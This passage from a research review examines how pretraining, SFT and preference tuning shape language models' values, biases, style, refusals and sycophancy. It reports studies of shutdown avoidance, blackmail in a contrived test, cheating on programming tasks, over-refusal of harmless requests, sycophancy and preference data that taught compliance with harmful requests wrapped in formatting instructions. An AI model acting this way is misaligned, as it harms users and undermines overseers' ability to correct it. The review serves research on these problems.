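The methods differ in how much they depend on the starting model. SFT moves a model towards the mix of positions in its demonstrations, largely regardless of where the model started. DPO shifts the starting model's odds of taking each position, and only if one side is preferred more often than the other. PPO and GRPO can reinforce only positions the model already expresses sometimes. In an ordinary pipeline, SFT comes first and the responses in a preference pair rarely differ in values, so SFT will usually appear to decide a model's positions. Different data could produce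 a different result with the same stages in the same order.

It is uncertain how much the algorithms themselves matter, because learning rates differed between methods. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, the learning rate was highest for SFT, slightly lower for DPO, and far lower for PPO and SimPO. In Liu and colleagues' study, it was far higher for SFT than for DPO and GRPO. In both studies, the methods that moved positions furthest were mostly those with higher learning rates. Neither study shows how much the pretrained model contributed. Bhatia and colleagues left that question for later work, and Liu and colleagues' base models chose the first option almost every time.

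Similar evidence from commercial models concerns safety behaviour rather than political positions. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 research update, Engels and colleagues applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through all of post-training. The SFT-only and released models were remarkably similar in how they handled ethical dilemmas, how often they refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones, and how often they cheated on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other model families. The result shows that Gemini's later training mostly left these behaviours unchanged, not that reinforcement learning can't change them.

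A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing the SFT examples that show these traits often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove the traits from the model. The traits it examines include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. One possible reason, suggested by Liu and colleagues' distillation results, is that answers can carry a teacher's tendencies without displaying them. Counting the stances in a dataset, as Bhatia and colleagues did for WildChat and Alpaca, may therefore miss part of what a model learns from it.

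## What comes from the pretrained model

A bias in a finished assistant may come from pretraining. The demonstrations used in instruction tuning cover only some questions, and on the others the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. Preference tuning mostly preserves biases that don't affect the reward.

Testing the base model first doesn't establish whether a bias came from pretraining, because base models often fail to answer. Suppose that a base model, asked whether a city should ban cars, supports the ban 30% of the time, opposes it 10% of the time and otherwise produces unrelated text. After tuning, it always answers, with 75% support and 25% opposition. Support has risen by 45 percentage points, but the ratio of support to opposition was already three to one before tuning.

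### Swapping models and tuning data

A more informative experiment is to tune each of two pretrained models separately on two datasets, producing four tuned models. A bias that comes from the tuning data should be similar in models tuned on the same dataset, while one that comes from pretraining should be similar in models built from the same pretrained model.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this experiment on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists have found in people. They used mostly management scenarios. To test for anchoring, they asked what percentage of the testing equipment a manager should allocate to a new protocol, with and without first asking whether it should be more than 74%. For most biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the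 larger one, and it is positive when the answer shifts in the direction people's answers usually do. A model that moved from 50% to 60% because of the anchor would score about 0.17.

The pretrained models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The datasets were Tülu 2, which consists of dialogues between users and assistants, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Before swapping the datasets, the researchers repeated the same training with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of newly added parameters. Some scores varied widely, such as those for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, where OLMo trained on Tülu 2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Because the direction of a bias can be wrong in a single run, they trained every combination of model and dataset three times. The table gives the average scores for four of the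 biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tülu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tülu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Status-quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The framing effect, in which a choice depends on how the same facts are described, clearly came mostly from pretraining. OLMo scored about 0.38 higher than T5 on average, while changing the finetuning dataset changed the score by only about 0.04. All six OLMo runs scored higher than all six T5 runs. The endowment effect, or overvaluing what one already owns, depended more on the finetuning data. OLMo's scores were far more negative after finetuning on Tülu 2 than on Flan, with no overlap between the scores of the three runs on each dataset.

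Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After tuning, every OLMo run had a negative score on valid arguments and every T5 run had a positive one, whichever dataset the researchers used. Before tuning, both scores were close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. The pretrained model apparently determined which way tuning would move the score, even though it didn't yet show the bias. Itzhak and colleagues call such a hidden tendency a *latent bias*. Alternatively, the base models may have been too poor at the task to show any bias.

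The researchers treated each model's scores on all 32 biases as a point in space and measured how well the points grouped. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models lie closer to their own group than to the other one. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. By the study's average distances, models were about 11% closer together when they shared a pretrained model and about 4% closer when they shared a dataset.

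Pretraining mattered more than the tuning data, but both groupings were weak. The tuning data also had a detectable effect when the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases "primarily originate" in pretraining, which is too strong a claim to base on such weak groupings.

The design may also have understated the effect of the instruction-tuning data. To save computing power, the researchers used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. They also trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters and trains only those, leaving the original ones fixed. Their T5 models averaged 0.10 on belief bias and 0.19 on status-quo bias, while the original Flan-T5, fully fine-tuned on all the data, scored 0.50 and 0.86. However, six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by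 pretrained model. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" here means everything about the starting model.

### The same swap for style

Recognisable style gives nearly the opposite result. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained classifiers to tell which of two models had written a text. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They then fine-tuned one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, once on Llama's answers and once on Gemma's. A classifier told the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

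The classifiers may have used content as well as wording, since they still worked well on paraphrased text. In a narrower test, the researchers kept only the Markdown formatting marks. A classifier choosing among four instruction-tuned models was then right 77.7% of the time. For four base models, accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some differences in layout exist before post-training. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) lists heading marks and bullet points among the features that distinguish pretrained models.

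Together, the two swaps suggest that the tuning data largely determine how an assistant writes, while more of its behaviour in decision problems comes from the pretrained model. The evidence for this contrast is indirect because the experiments used different models, datasets and amounts of training. Neither experiment measured both style and choices in the same four models.

### Reward models with different starting points

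Pretraining can also affect preference tuning through the reward model. Developers usually make a reward model by modifying an existing language model to output a single score, then training it on preference pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the starting model affects what the reward model scores highly.

The researchers compared ten leading open reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma. The 54 prompts were all rewordings of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" or the same question about the worst thing. Each reward model scored a list of possible one-word answers. The researchers then compared the ranks of words about *agency*, meaning individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

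When asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups still favored communion words over agency words. On average, the top ten answers included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

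The questions about the worst thing are a useful control because if a model ranks "freedom" highly just because it tends to use the word, the word should also rank highly as the worst thing. For agency and communion the pattern reversed, as expected if the ranks reflect approval. In a second test, with words about five moral concerns, it reversed clearly only for care. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma-based models did for both questions, which may reflect a tendency to use those words and is weaker evidence of a value.

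Three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size might explain some of the difference. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of two language models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. It appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it existed before either company's post-training.

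### How much preference data it took

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of these two models, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the difference on the "greatest thing" prompt shrank during the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, then levelled off without disappearing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the difference largely disappeared only at roughly 100,000 pairs. Every run went through its data twice, so larger datasets also meant more training steps, and either the extra data or the extra steps could have reduced the difference.

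Even 106,000 pairs didn't close the gap between a third model, Qwen2.5-3B, and either of the others. Another team's reward models still differed strongly by starting model after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to write text. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that the base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects on language models during reinforcement learning than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

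By contrast, in *From Lists to Emojis*, a few hundred pairs gave a reward model a strong preference for lists, probably because those pairs isolated the list. Ordinary pairs rarely contrast agency with communion, so they leave the inherited ranking largely in place. If so, a small number of pairs that contrast "freedom" with "love" might close the gap much faster than 100,000 general ones, though Christian and colleagues did not try this.

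### One score for a value and a format

Christian and colleagues used the closed form in reverse, much as DPO does, to find which answers most distinguish two language models. The log-ratio of any two models' probabilities can serve as the reward that would turn one into the other. Their formula for the tuned model contains $\exp(\beta r)$ instead of the usual $\exp(r/\beta)$, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of the usual one, and a larger value means a weaker pull towards the reference model. They then follow the usual convention and write the implicit reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio, which is inconsistent with their first formula. This doesn't affect their results, because their score leaves out $\beta$.

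A plain log-ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would write. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a trillion, the ratio is 1,000, although no user will ever see the token. The *mixture-weighted log-ratio* corrects for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

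Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to a token as the start of the answer. Swapping the models changes only the sign of the score. To check the score, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and all ten ranked at the top.

Next, they scored the roughly 85,500 tokens that Gemma and Llama share on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model as $p$ and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as $q$. Llama favours tokens with positive scores, and Gemma favours those with negative scores.

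| First token | Against Gemma 2 2B | Against Gemma 2 9B | Against Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | +0.504 | +0.830 | +1.294 |
| Love | −0.386 | −0.620 | −0.644 |
| `**` (opens bold text) | −0.506 | −0.007 | −0.001 |

Against the smallest Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, and the lowest two belonged to the bold mark and "Love". To see what such a score means, suppose that Gemma opens with the bold mark 29% of the time and Llama 1% of the time. The score is then

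$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.29+0.01)\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.29} \approx 0.15 \times (-3.37) \approx -0.505.$$

If the percentages for "Freedom" were reversed, it would score +0.505. These probabilities are invented, and other pairs of probabilities would give the same scores. Under the editing test, bolding the answer is a style difference and choosing "Love" or "Freedom" is a value difference, but the formula gives the same kind of score for both.

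Differences in formatting can also distort the measured differences in values. An answer of "Love" in bold begins with the bold mark, so the score counts it as formatting and not as "Love". Suppose a small Gemma answers "Love" 80% of the time, half of those times in bold, a larger one answers "Love" just as often but never in bold, and Llama opens with "Love" 5% of the time. The word's score then goes from −0.47 to −1.18, even though the two Gemmas give the same answer equally often. In the actual results, the score for "Love" went from −0.386 to −0.620 as the bold mark almost disappeared. Part of the value gap that Christian and colleagues describe as widening with model size may therefore be a change in formatting. Comparing the first word after any formatting would avoid the problem.

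The rise in the score for "Freedom" is also less meaningful than it looks, because Gemma almost never opens with the word at either score. If Llama gives the word a probability of 30%, the increase from 0.83 to 1.29 corresponds to a fall in Gemma's probability from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 18,000. Still, the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" remained in the larger models, where the bold mark nearly vanished. This is good evidence that the contrast doesn't depend on the formatting.

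### What a single word can show

One-word answers, like option numbers, keep most differences in style out of the comparison, and researchers can score every possible token instead of relying on a sample. These answers are good evidence that two models rank certain words differently when answering the same question.

However, the first token isn't always the whole answer. The tokens Llama favoured included "That", "Un", "Har" and "Friend". "That" probably opens a sentence, and the other three could begin the communion words "Unity", "Harmony" and "Friendship". A list of first tokens can therefore make Llama's answers look more focused on agency than the full answers would.

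Even a complete word doesn't show what the model would recommend. Someone who puts freedom first might oppose a car ban because it restricts drivers or support one because it lets children walk to school alone. Christian and colleagues mention that their earlier search for high-scoring multi-token answers found similar patterns, but they call this preliminary. They also did not tune a language model against the reward models, so the effect on an assistant's longer answers is inferred.

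A model's preference for one word may disappear when the question changes. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models 4,442 questions such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and then put each question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a repeated answer *deep* if it usually returns in the new situations and *shallow* if it doesn't. In the four post-trained models they tested, only about a quarter of the repeated answers were deep. Christian and colleagues varied their wording much less, so the word preferences they found have not been tested in a comparable way.

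Vo and colleagues also followed OLMo 3 7B through its training stages. Deep answers rose only from 9.8% of questions in the pretrained model to 12.6% in the final one, while shallow answers rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Because a stable total could hide changes in the answers themselves, they also compared the answers. After SFT, the model's most persistent answers matched the pretrained model's 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the least persistent. Most, but not all, of the most persistent preferences therefore seem to come from pretraining. Few of these questions concern values, so the study is mainly a warning about measuring any preference with one prompt.

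### Changing only the pretraining text

Swapping whole models doesn't show what about pretraining matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the text by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its content about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

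The test questions described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. Before post-training, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model pretrained with added examples of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. Both models then went through the same SFT and DPO. Afterwards, with a system prompt to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, they chose the bad action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively. Because the post-training was the same, this difference must come from the pretraining text or from chance variation between training runs.

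The added examples of bad behaviour raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The ranking of the base models therefore did not reliably predict their ranking after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it.

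OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more negative result. The researchers added the same documents about misbehaving AI during midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. The documents made the model's choices worse on questions close to their content, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. The influence of early text on behaviour may therefore depend on how much post-training follows and how closely the test resembles that text.

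How much the pretrained model matters also depends on what the tuning data cover. When Liu and colleagues trained base models directly on survey opinions, the sequence of training methods had more effect than the choice of base model on how far the models exaggerated the majority view. Pretraining can matter more when the tuning data fit several values equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning. In one example, one model's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and another's explained them by loyalty to America. After fine-tuning on the same conversations about cheese, each model favoured the value from its own documents on other subjects.

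## Refusals, hedging and agreement as style or value

The editing test works well on bullet points and on answers that plainly support or oppose a car ban. It is harder to apply when an assistant refuses a request, hedges its claims, stays neutral on a contested question or agrees with the user. The wording of these answers is partly style and partly the position itself.

### Refusals

A refusal usually comes with stock phrases, such as an apology, a mention of the assistant's guidelines and an offer to talk about something else. Replacing all of these with "No" would not change the decision. Refusals can also depend on the wording of the request. A model that won't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program is probably reacting to the word rather than acting on a moral priority.

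An editor could cut the apology from a refusal without changing the decision to refuse, but couldn't turn the refusal into an answer without supplying the help that the model withheld. Under the editing test, the apology is style and the decision to refuse is value, because it puts caution ahead of the user's request. A researcher can investigate what a model is cautious about by changing a request's vocabulary while keeping its meaning. If the refusals disappear, the model was mostly reacting to the words, whereas if they persist, it is more likely to be responding to the harm the request could do.

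### One habit that looks like many values

How often a model refuses can distort a measure of its values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through its training stages with an existing set of 43,960 queries. Each query involves an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265, which includes intellectual property rights, luxury and trauma responsiveness. For each query, Claude Opus 4 had written seven sample answers per value, ranging from strong opposition (0) to strong support (6). A judge model scored OLMo's answer on both scales by comparing it with these samples, and the value with the higher score won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to rank the values.

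Safety-related values, such as trauma responsiveness and age-appropriateness, rose during instruction tuning and fell during DPO. Values that the researchers class as "non-safe", such as luxury and sexual freedom, rose during DPO. The final RL stage changed the ranking least, perhaps because its rewards came only from tasks with checkable answers.

For some values, however, the sample answers showing the strongest support were consistently refusals. Declining a request, for example, may show the most respect for intellectual property. Sun and colleagues gave each value a *refusal score*, the share of its level-6 sample answers that were refusals, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 frontier models. Many of the rankings were closely related to the refusal scores. Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values higher, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them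 lower.

Suppose two models give the same answers whenever they both answer, but one refuses more often. An evaluation would rate that model higher on every value whose strongest expression is a refusal. It would therefore show many differences in values, even though the models differ only in how often they refuse.

To remove this confound, Sun and colleagues built a new evaluation from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with no refusals among the sample answers. Changes in OLMo's values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. They infer that a broader tendency towards safety was also changing. This is plausible because a cautious model can prioritise a protective value and still answer the question. But OLMo may have refused some of the new queries, since the screening relied on a different model.

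### Predicting value changes from preference data

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict what DPO would change before any training took place. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Let $\bar a(x,y)$ be the SFT checkpoint's activations for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $u_v$ be the direction in activation space that represents value $v$, which the researchers derived from the sample answers. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the predicted change in the value is

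$$\hat\Delta_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar a(x_i,y_{w,i})-\bar a(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\cdot u_v .$$

This measures how far the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in the direction of the value, averaged over all $N$ pairs. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. But most of the change came from OLMo becoming less inclined to refuse, so the method was probably mainly detecting the drop in refusals.

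The prediction failed for one dataset, the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, yet training on them made OLMo less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what OLMo would have written itself. A model trained on such pairs learns which of two poor answers is better, but not how either compares with a refusal.

The starting model also matters. When Sun and colleagues reversed the labels in a smaller sample of OLMo's preference data, the high-refusal values rose, and the overall change was larger than with the original labels. The SFT checkpoint already leaned towards caution and was easier to push further that way than to push back.

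In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made similar predictions for Dolci, the preference dataset used for OLMo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features, to find what distinguished chosen from rejected answers. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and checked which features changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the changes for features of answers in general, and 58% for features tied to a particular kind of prompt. Broad habits, such as formatting and refusal, seem easier to predict than habits that appear only on certain topics.

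### Why stances can hold still while refusals fall

The fall in safety-related values seems to conflict with Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that standard preference data hardly changes a model's stances, but both could be right because the studies measured different things. Suppose an SFT checkpoint refuses 30 of 100 questions about immigration and gives balanced answers to the other 70, and that after DPO it gives balanced answers to all 100. A judge choosing between support, neutral and oppose could label every answer neutral both times and find no drift. In Sun and colleagues' evaluation, each lost refusal could mean one fewer win for a protective value.

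A stance on one topic also differs from a priority between two values. A model could support immigration as often as before while giving less weight to caution in a question about medication. A rank correlation between two stages measures how much the order of the values changed, but not how much the answers did.

The data also differed. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers rarely took different sides. Dolci includes pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. Those answers may not differ in stance, but they differ widely in caution. OLMo's instruction tuning had also used datasets designed to teach safety, so its refusal rate started higher and had more room to drop.

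### A formatting instruction that weakened refusals

Preference tuning can also make refusals depend on what looks like a matter of style. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on 120 harmful requests, each followed by a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They sampled 100 answers to each request and used a judge model to identify the ones that complied. The SFT checkpoint almost never complied, with or without the formatting instruction. The DPO checkpoint complied 7.63% of the time with the instruction and rarely without it.

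To trace this behaviour, the researchers computed the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 preference pairs, as Sun and colleagues later did. They then collected 150 prompts that produced the new behaviour. For each prompt, they ran two answers through the SFT checkpoint, a harmful one written by the DPO checkpoint and a harmless one written by the SFT checkpoint. They subtracted the harmless answer's activations from the harmful answer's, then averaged the results across prompts to get a direction for the behaviour. The preference pairs whose own differences pointed most nearly in this direction were the likely causes.

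Adding this direction to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised harmful compliance from 0% to 29% when the formatting instruction was present, but had little effect without that instruction. The direction therefore represented more than a general willingness to cause harm.

In the highest-ranked pairs, a harmful request often came with detailed instructions on tone or format, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. In another run, they kept these pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected labels. The table also includes the results of changing 30,000 random pairs.

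| Change to the preference data | Harmful compliance, with formatting instruction | Refusals of safe requests | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 6.8% | 72.5% |
| Random pairs removed | 6.67% | 8.8% | 72.0% |
| Traced pairs removed | 2.86% | 9.2% | 72.9% |
| Random pairs swapped | 4.96% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Traced pairs swapped | 1.66% | 11.2% | 68.2% |

Removing the traced pairs cut harmful compliance by 63%, far more than removing random ones, which is good evidence that these pairs caused much of the behaviour. Swapping their labels cut harmful compliance by 78%, but swapping the labels of random pairs produced nearly half that reduction. Random swaps weaken everything the model learns from DPO, which may also be why the maths score fell. The published margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate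 of 8.18%, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise.

GPT-4o had graded the answers in the preference data, which came from 20 language models. Four of these models contributed an unusually large share of the traced pairs. Removing all data from the four worst models reduced harmful compliance to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on the method used to identify them.

The traced pairs also directly rewarded compliance with harmful requests, so OLMo did not lose its refusals merely as a side effect of learning to follow formatting instructions. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped pairs by their apparent effects, those associated with bold titles and longer greetings formed separate clusters from those associated with compliance. The model seems to have learned specifically to comply when a request comes with detailed instructions. An instruction that affects only the form of an answer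 could then determine whether the model refused.

Calling the traced pairs mislabelled, as Xiao and Aranguri do, is partly a value judgement. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study from Aranguri's employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, summarises pairs from both ends of the ranking. Several of the highest-ranked pairs involve crude comedy, and some of the lowest-ranked reward the model for refusing requests that look harmless. Swapping the labels of the traced pairs may therefore teach the model to refuse more in general. Refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 11.2%, though each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points.

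### Harmful and harmless refusals

If preference tuning made a model give less weight to harm, refusals of harmful requests should fall while refusals of harmless ones stay about the same. If it trained the model to answer whenever possible, both kinds of refusal should fall. In OLMo 2, refusals of safe requests fell from 14.4% after SFT to 6.8% after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues found that both kinds fell when they trained models of different sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, on Dolci. These results suggest a general shift towards answering. This shift is still a change of value under the editing test, because the model gives less priority to caution, but it is less specific than a new tolerance for harm.

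Refusals of harmful and harmless requests can also change separately. Bhalla and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded activations associated with refusal. Across several models, this fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones, and it preserved much of the improvement in general ability from DPO.

Ai2 (2026), the developer of OLMo, describes the loss of refusals as a known regression, giving the example of a user who asks for dangerous instructions as part of a story or hypothetical. Ai2 notes that Bhalla and colleagues traced only part of the regression to individual preference pairs. Other models may not follow this pattern, since Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT rather than later stages such as RL.

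### Hedging

Some hedges, such as "It's worth noting that", are filler. Others, such as the medical disclaimers that Lin and colleagues counted as stylistic, are advice. A word like "probably" is harder to classify. Removing it strengthens the answer's endorsement of a claim, so the editing test counts the removal as a change of value, even though confidence in a fact isn't a moral or political priority. Confidence becomes relevant to values when it changes the advice, since a patient might act on "this is safe" but not on "this is probably safe".

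If a model hedges equally often on claims it gets right and claims it gets wrong, its hedging is little more than a habit of style, because it doesn't help the reader judge which claims are accurate. Evaluators can also hold the wording fixed by having the model choose between two prepared recommendations, one cautious and one bold. If training has made the model's prose more cautious but left its choices unchanged, only the style has changed.

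A model can also keep its cautious wording while becoming more willing to comply with unsafe requests. In an example from Bhalla and colleagues, the SFT checkpoint refused an unsafe request, while the DPO checkpoint followed it more closely and added disclaimers. With a count of cautious phrases, this change could have gone unnoticed or looked like an increase in caution.

The same researchers showed that training can change a model's confidence in much the same way as its tone. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an SFT dataset, and the chosen answers to 5% of the prompts in a DPO dataset, to sound overconfident. This was enough to make Llama 3.1 8B more overconfident, and the same procedure made models more cheerful or more formal. The judge only checked whether an answer showed the trait, so the experiment doesn't show whether overconfidence changed what the model recommended.

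### Neutrality on contested questions

A balanced answer often lists arguments for and against, then closes by saying that opinions differ. This layout is style, because an editor could cut the answer to "There are good arguments on both sides" and it would be just as neutral. But adding "On balance, the city should ban cars" would change what the answer recommends, so the lack of a recommendation is not style. Neutrality also implies that the question is open, which is reasonable for a car ban but misleading for a question that the evidence has settled, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

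A researcher can test whether a model's neutrality is only a format by asking for a one-sentence recommendation. If the model readily gives one, the neutrality was only a format, but if it still declines, it is withholding a position. The choice of topics on which a model stays neutral may also reflect a value bias, even if every balanced answer is fair. For example, a model might give both sides on abortion but take a side on the death penalty.

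A single "neutral" label hides some of these differences. Many of the neutral answers in WildChat were refusals, which give the reader much less information than a careful account of both sides. The length of an answer can also affect its label. Bhatia and colleagues stopped each answer after 256 tokens, so a long, balanced answer that began with the case for immigration might have been cut off before the case against, and the judge could then have labelled it supportive. Preference tuning tends to make answers longer, so this limit might account for some of the fall in neutral answers in their UltraFeedback results. Repeating the measurement with a higher limit would test this.

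### Agreement with the user

Compliments and echoes of the user's wording are style if deleting them leaves the answer's conclusion unchanged. If the conclusion changes to match the user's opinion, the model has a value bias, because its answer favors the user's approval over its own assessment. The term *sycophancy* usually covers both. To separate them, a researcher can ask the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and compare the conclusions after removing any praise.

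Measuring stance with neutral questions would miss this bias. Suppose a model always sides with the user on the car ban. If half its users support the ban and half oppose it, the model will support the ban in half its answers and look impartial.

Bhalla and colleagues predicted from Dolci that DPO would make a model more sycophantic about physics. In one of their examples, the DPO checkpoint accepted a user's speculative framing more readily instead of correcting it, which changes what the answer endorses. But their reported score measured how much the model praised the user, and praise alone can be a matter of style. On general tests of sycophancy, the SFT checkpoint already scored high, and DPO changed the score only slightly.

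Attempts to keep models from learning sycophancy about physics during DPO reduced it on average, but not by a statistically reliable amount. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that this habit overlaps with others the models learn from the same data. They found similar overlap in formatting. When they tried to limit one of five features (bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules or tables), most methods reduced the others as well. Features that are easy to count separately may still be linked in training.

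In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching a model one value also makes it more agreeable. For each of 15 values, including honesty, justice, creativity and deception, they selected preference pairs in which only one answer expressed the value and marked that answer as chosen. They trained eight models on these pairs with DPO. In the main experiments, they also used a system prompt to instruct the model to express the value.

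All the resulting models showed more empathy and validated the user more than the originals, whichever value the researchers had targeted. Refusals of harmful requests rose when the target was empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and fell when it was violence, deception or, most of all, creativity. A model can therefore become warmer towards users without becoming more willing to comply with harmful requests.

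These results are weaker evidence about DPO than they seem, because the system prompt affected models that were already assistants much more than training did. The table shows how often OLMo 2 expressed the target value, averaged over all 15 values.

| OLMo 2 13B | Original | System prompt only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| SFT checkpoint | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
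| Final model | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

The researchers measured empathy and validation while using both methods together, so the prompt may account for much of the increase. They also compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on random pairs from the same datasets. Ordinary preference data may make a model more validating regardless of which value the researchers select for.

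Many of the study's "values" are also partly style. Arora and colleagues define them as behavioural traits that text can express, such as empathy shown by acknowledging the user's feelings. An editor could often delete "That sounds difficult" without changing the advice that follows. People also had trouble recognising empathy, confirming it in only 38% of the answers they checked from the empathy dataset, compared with 94% for legality. The researchers suggest that people expect empathy from every assistant and notice only an unusual amount of it.

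An assistant can acknowledge someone's feelings and still disagree, so validation isn't necessarily sycophancy. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, as described by Arora and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that warmth affects an answer's content. Ibrahim and colleagues trained several models on existing answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became more sycophantic and made more errors on factual and medical questions. If the rewriting changed only the tone, training on a difference in style changed what the models endorsed. But GPT-4 may also have passed on some of its own values in the rewritten answers, a risk that Arora and colleagues raise.

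## Whether answers converge in phrasing or in opinion

A post-trained model usually gives more similar answers than its base model does when asked the same question several times. The answers may be more alike in their wording, their content or the positions they take. Shared wording is a matter of style, but a shared position could mean that training has narrowed the range of views the model endorses.

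Some researchers blame preference tuning for uniform opinions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cite 2024 work by Chakraborty and colleagues in which RLHF with a single reward could amplify majority preferences until they dominated almost completely. They also cite studies that trace the loss of variety to DPO in storytelling and to SFT in reasoning. They argue that such work has not separated the effects of the training method from those of the training data.

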